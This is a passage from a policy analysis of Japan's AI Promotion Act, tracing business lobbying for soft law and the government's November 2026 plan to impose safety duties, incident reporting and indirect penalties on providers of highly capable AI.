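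Politicians had also set the direction early. The ruling party's AI white paper came before Keidanren's 2023 proposals. At the December 2024 meeting, the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, credited the party's AI project team with the aim of making Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country". The government repeated the aim in its *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025).

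At the study group's first meeting, on 2 August 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave it four principles: balance innovation with safety, keep the system flexible, make it work with other countries' rules, and have the government buy and use AI properly. Under the first, he said that guidelines would be the base, with measures to match the size of the risk. Keidanren began its survey four weeks later and organised the questions around those principles, so its members were responding to a plan that the prime minister had already announced.

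Other lobbies also argued for soft law. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation led by Hiroshi Mikitani, filed *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2025) on 23 January. It wanted to rely mainly on soft law, with as little hard law as possible, and warned that penalties could discourage research. Unlike Keidanren, it made this case in a formal public comment. Keidanren's contribution is difficult to isolate because so many companies and associations asked for the same thing.

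Events abroad probably helped to keep the Act light. President Trump revoked the previous US administration's AI order on 20 January 2025, and Hiroki Habuka discussed the wider turn away from regulation in an analysis for the think tank CSIS that February. The change of US administration may have made Japan's policy easier to defend, but it cannot have been the source of it, because the panel had already approved its rule on voluntary effort in December 2024.

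The minutes and drafting papers for the AI Promotion Act contain no proposed fine that Keidanren then defeated. In the revision of Japan's privacy law, by contrast, officials were considering a specific penalty and companies openly opposed it. The Japan Times reported in July 2025 that the government had postponed the revision amid business opposition to fines. This does not prove that the opposition caused the delay, but it is the sort of sequence one would expect if business had blocked a rule.

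The privacy dispute also suggests that Keidanren may have influenced the AI law indirectly. Officials who expect a long fight with business over fines may leave them out of the first draft. If that happened here, Keidanren affected the law through its reputation and its members' economic weight, without having to ask. No document from the drafting shows officials reasoning this way, and the ministries' long preference for guidelines and Kishida's instructions are enough to explain the missing penalties.

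## The Act in force and the 2026 plan to add penalties

In its first year, the AI Promotion Act mostly served to promote AI. The government issued guidelines and wrote a national plan, while Keidanren turned to older laws that restrict what AI may do. The government then began to revise the Act. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would place duties on providers of highly capable AI and penalise those that defy the authorities.

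### The first guidelines and plans

On 19 December 2025, the government issued voluntary guidelines on the proper research, development and use of AI. The Japan Association of New Economy objected to the way officials had consulted on them. It repeated the complaint in June 2026, when the government allowed less than a week for comments on its second AI Basic Plan. The association asked for about a month. Under agile governance, the government is supposed to revise rules together with business, which is hard to do in a few days.

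The government adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. Cabinet Office officials had grouped its measures in a draft outline into faster use of AI, stronger development, leadership in AI governance, and continuing change in society. On 10 July 2026 the AI Strategic Headquarters approved a draft of the second plan. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised public and private investment in "vertical AI", meaning systems for a particular field, and "physical AI", such as robots, according to the Prime Minister's Office. She also announced that the government would review the AI Promotion Act so that it could evaluate highly capable models, and would strengthen the AI Safety Institute, the public body that assesses them.

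Officials gave much the same reason for spreading AI as Keidanren had. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2 percent of working hours, equal to about 12 million workers. Adoption was still low in some fields that need staff. In October, officials put generative AI use at 8.9 percent in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4 percent in logistics and transport, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). One set of figures cannot show whether the Act has helped.

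### What Keidanren asked for next

Keidanren published its yearly requests for regulatory reform on 16 September 2025, two weeks after the Act took full effect. It asked the government to review rules constantly as technology changed, and argued that regulation must not hinder innovation while the workforce is shrinking.

In a presentation on 9 January 2026, Keidanren asked the government's regulatory reform working group on digital technology and AI to allow AI services that rewrite a contract to suit the background of a particular deal. The justice ministry had advised in August 2023 that such services might break Article 72 of the Attorney Act, which bars anyone except a lawyer or a law firm from handling legal matters for a fee. Keidanren also wanted a clear list of the legal work inside companies that AI may do.

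Keidanren argued that the restriction leaves companies with a worse tool. General chatbots are easy to use and give plausible answers to any question, whether right or wrong, while nobody offers the specialised service. One company expected such a service to halve the 8,000 hours a year that its 20 legal staff spend on 4,000 contracts, which would free about a tenth of their working time. Keidanren applied this one company's expected saving to roughly 50,000 legal staff across Japan and called the result a "bold" estimate.

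Keidanren also thought that companies without easy access to a lawyer would gain the most. But those companies would also be the least able to notice a bad correction, and the purpose of Article 72 is to protect people from unqualified legal help. As safeguards, Keidanren suggested that the law could oblige companies to set up a proper way of checking the AI's output, or require lawyers to supervise the service's development. It was therefore willing to accept statutory duties in return for permission to do something that the law may forbid.

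### The drive to remove obstacles

The government took up the subject of reserved professions in late 2026. On 22 October, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara opened a new council on AI and digital reform and told ministers to write, by the end of the year, principles for changing regulation, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The government asked companies to name, by 30 October, rules that obstruct AI, 日本時事新聞 reported.

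On 24 November a panel under the Digital Agency discussed how far AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed people. It also considered who is responsible when an AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, makes a contract, according to 日本時事新聞. Three days later the government's Regulatory Reform Council added driverless taxis and the use of AI in licensed professions to its agenda. It expects to report around May 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始* (2026).

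Keidanren's request about lawyers fits this agenda, but the agenda is much wider, and others had asked for parts of it. At the October council, for instance, outside experts wanted the government to settle who is bound by an AI agent's contract, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026).

The Diet had already changed the law in July 2026 to ease limits on using personal data to develop AI and to strengthen safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

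### Article 16 and the limits of cooperation

Article 16 lets the state look into harmful uses of AI, but a company can decline to answer. In its outline of 18 November 2026, the Cabinet Office's review group wrote that some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries under the article, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The group did not name the companies or the inquiries. Its finding does not show how often companies refuse, or whether the companies that refused run systems that could do much harm.

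The refusals matter because, under the 2025 Interim Report, the state should legislate only where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to work. The panel had not said how much failure would be enough to justify legislation. The review group now had at least some evidence of failure, though it also relied on new dangers and on laws abroad.

A member of the AI Strategy Council had defended the original Act's lack of force in June 2025, arguing that officials and companies would talk more openly without the threat of punishment. In November 2025 slides, the Cabinet Office was still presenting the Act as a model for the world that combined innovation with attention to risk. Openness may well have improved the answers of companies that were willing to give them, but it does nothing about a company that stays silent.

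The review group discussed the problem at its first meeting on 28 October. Its minutes do not name speakers. One member thought that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).

A member also questioned whether the state could use Article 16 to demand a report when harm was only likely, since the article covers cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed. Waiting for a victim is too late for a model that might help someone build a weapon. The usual reply is that existing laws already cover dangerous conduct, but a participant pointed out that sector laws apply close to the point of use and leave the development and testing of models without rules.

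More cautious members did not want the AI law to cover every risk involving AI. They thought privacy rules and sector laws should continue to handle the risks they can. They also warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a duty applied to them. These are good reasons to keep a law narrow and clear, but not strong reasons to have no duties at all.

The objection about foreign companies is harder to answer. If Japan cannot enforce a duty abroad, the burden falls mostly on Japanese companies that obey it. The voluntary system has a similar weakness, and a penalty improves on it only if the government can put pressure on a foreign company through a local subsidiary, its sales in Japan or its reputation.

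### The review group and its first draft

The review group has seven members: a University of Tokyo professor as chair, two other professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI firm ABEJA, and Miho Naganuma, who represents Keidanren. No member represents consumers. Naganuma also sits on the larger AI strategy expert panel to which the group reports, but the minutes of that panel's first meeting list her under NEC, her employer. The review group's minutes omit speakers' names, so none of the remarks above can be attributed to her or to Keidanren.

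Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the first meeting that a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation no longer fitted the problem. The ruling party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) had included a similar idea in May, in a section on moving from the strength of regulation to the "design of trust".

The group's secretariat presented a draft on 11 November that divided AI into models above a certain capability level and all others, and risks into a specified set and all others. Officials saw a strong need for hard law only where a highly capable model poses one of the specified risks. They wanted existing laws and guidelines to cover all other cases.

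The draft also distinguished AI service providers from users. Officials thought criminal and sector law could handle most misuse by users, while no existing law gave providers comparable duties. They therefore proposed that providers take safety measures and report to the state, which could make recommendations and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties. According to a Kyodo report relayed by IT之家, the aim was to be able to deal with malicious companies that refuse to discuss a problem.

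### What the six companies wanted

At the same meeting the group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers of Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan and published the other four. 日本時事新聞 summarised three of them:

- **Anthropic Japan** called developers' voluntary efforts "insufficient" and supported government oversight with clear rules limited to developers of the most advanced models. It favoured binding duties such as incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to count in every country.
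- **Google** warned against a "rigid approach" and opposed duties that a provider must meet before it releases a model. It wanted incident reports limited to events such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan, and safety standards that apply to every provider, whatever its size or country and whether or not it publishes its model's weights.
- **SB Intuitions**, SoftBank's AI developer, wanted the state to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. It also asked for rules that work equally well on services run from abroad, so that the burden would not fall on domestic companies.

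All of these parties have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic already has to deal with binding rules in Europe and California, so a Japanese law that accepted the same paperwork would probably add little burden. A domestic developer benefits if its foreign rivals have the same duties. Even so, Anthropic's paper weakens the claim that only people outside the industry want binding rules. Preferred Networks had trusted the market to deal with unethical AI, while Anthropic, a leading developer, argued that its own industry needed supervision.

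### Who would be covered

The group circulated its outline a week later, on 18 November, without meeting in person. The outline limited the new rules to dangers that had become prominent since the Act passed: cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. It rejected a single law for all AI risks.

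A provider would be covered only if its AI could play a central part in causing such harm and people in Japan used the service "to a certain extent". Foreign services would be covered on the same terms as Japanese ones. The group was considering an exemption for AI whose design makes it low-risk, such as a system built for one narrow purpose.

Many companies build products on someone else's model. The group thought the original provider should take the safety measures, and it was wary of placing the same duties on a company that only adds an already regulated model to its service. This division of duties would settle part of Keidanren's long-standing complaint about unclear responsibilities, but only for the gravest risks, not for everyday problems such as a faulty hiring tool.

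The outline has no figure for the capability threshold. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, while California and some other American states use 10²⁶. Such a number is easy to check, but a member of the group expected the computing power needed for a given ability to fall. A fixed number would then miss newer models that are just as dangerous, so the member also wanted tests of what a model can do. Tests measure the danger more directly but make it harder for a company to know in advance whether the law applies.

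### Duties and penalties

On 27 November the government's panel outlined the bill itself. Jiji Press reported that it would oblige providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Another Kyodo report relayed by IT之家 also mentioned compulsory reports of serious incidents and new penalties. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, gave a fuller account. Together with the outline of 18 November, these reports suggest the following sequence:

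1. The provider takes measures to make its AI safe against the listed dangers.
2. It reports serious harm to the government, which can also demand information.
3. If officials find the safety measures inadequate, they recommend improvements.
4. If the provider does not comply, officials can order it to.
5. The provider faces a penalty if it defies the order.

The group called these penalties "indirect". A provider that neglected safety would break its duty but could be punished only if it also refused to respond to the authorities. Members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct punishment at the first meeting, but the group chose the milder approach.

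The milder option would address much of the 2025 panel's worry about writing offences into a statute, because officials can use an order to specify what one company must do about one model, and the company knows this before it risks a penalty. Companies that tend to overreact to vague rules would also have less to fear.

The disadvantage is that enforcement may come too late. A careless provider loses nothing until officials notice the problem and step in, and an attacker could use the model before they do. Officials therefore rely heavily on incident reports, but the outline of 18 November is unclear about when failing to report would be penalised. Its list of provisions includes penalties for breaking the duty to report, which seem to cover a company that conceals an accident. Its explanation, however, mentions only companies that ignore a recommendation or a request for a report. On that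 reading, a company could hide an accident without penalty as long as nobody in government knew enough to ask about it.

According to Faisal, the bill would also punish false reports, permit on-site inspections and allow the government to name companies that do not comply. Companies that disobey an order could be fined up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and individuals could go to prison for up to a year. Jiji's report contains no such figures, and the outline of 18 November had left the amounts open. That fine would be small for a global AI company. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and the American state laws allow civil penalties of up to $1 million. Executives might worry more about publicity and prison than about the fine.

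The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, in Faisal's account during the 2027 ordinary session.

### What remains of the soft-law design

Most AI in Japan would stay under guidelines and existing laws. The review group wrote in its outline that regulating AI development and use as such was "not appropriate" and that Japan did not need to change its basic policy of promoting AI. It also promised to align the new rules with those of other countries, avoid duplicate paperwork and take care with trade secrets, all of which companies had requested at the hearing.

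The government is also still producing soft law. An expert group has been revising the section on risks in the AI Guidelines for Business since August 2026, although officials kept their briefing papers for its first three meetings private, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026). The government also drafted non-binding rules on generative AI and intellectual property that urge companies to disclose how they collect training data, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*.

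The government would stop relying on goodwill where the possible harm is greatest. It would also give a small group of providers separate duties, whereas Article 7 treats companies alike.

The plan is close to what Keidanren's members said they could accept in the 2024 survey, where they wanted hard law kept for risks that existing laws don't cover. It would probably place little burden on most of them, because they use AI or build on other companies' models, and the companies that the reports name as likely targets are all foreign. Members that develop large models, such as NTT, have more at stake in where the group sets the threshold, which it has not yet decided.
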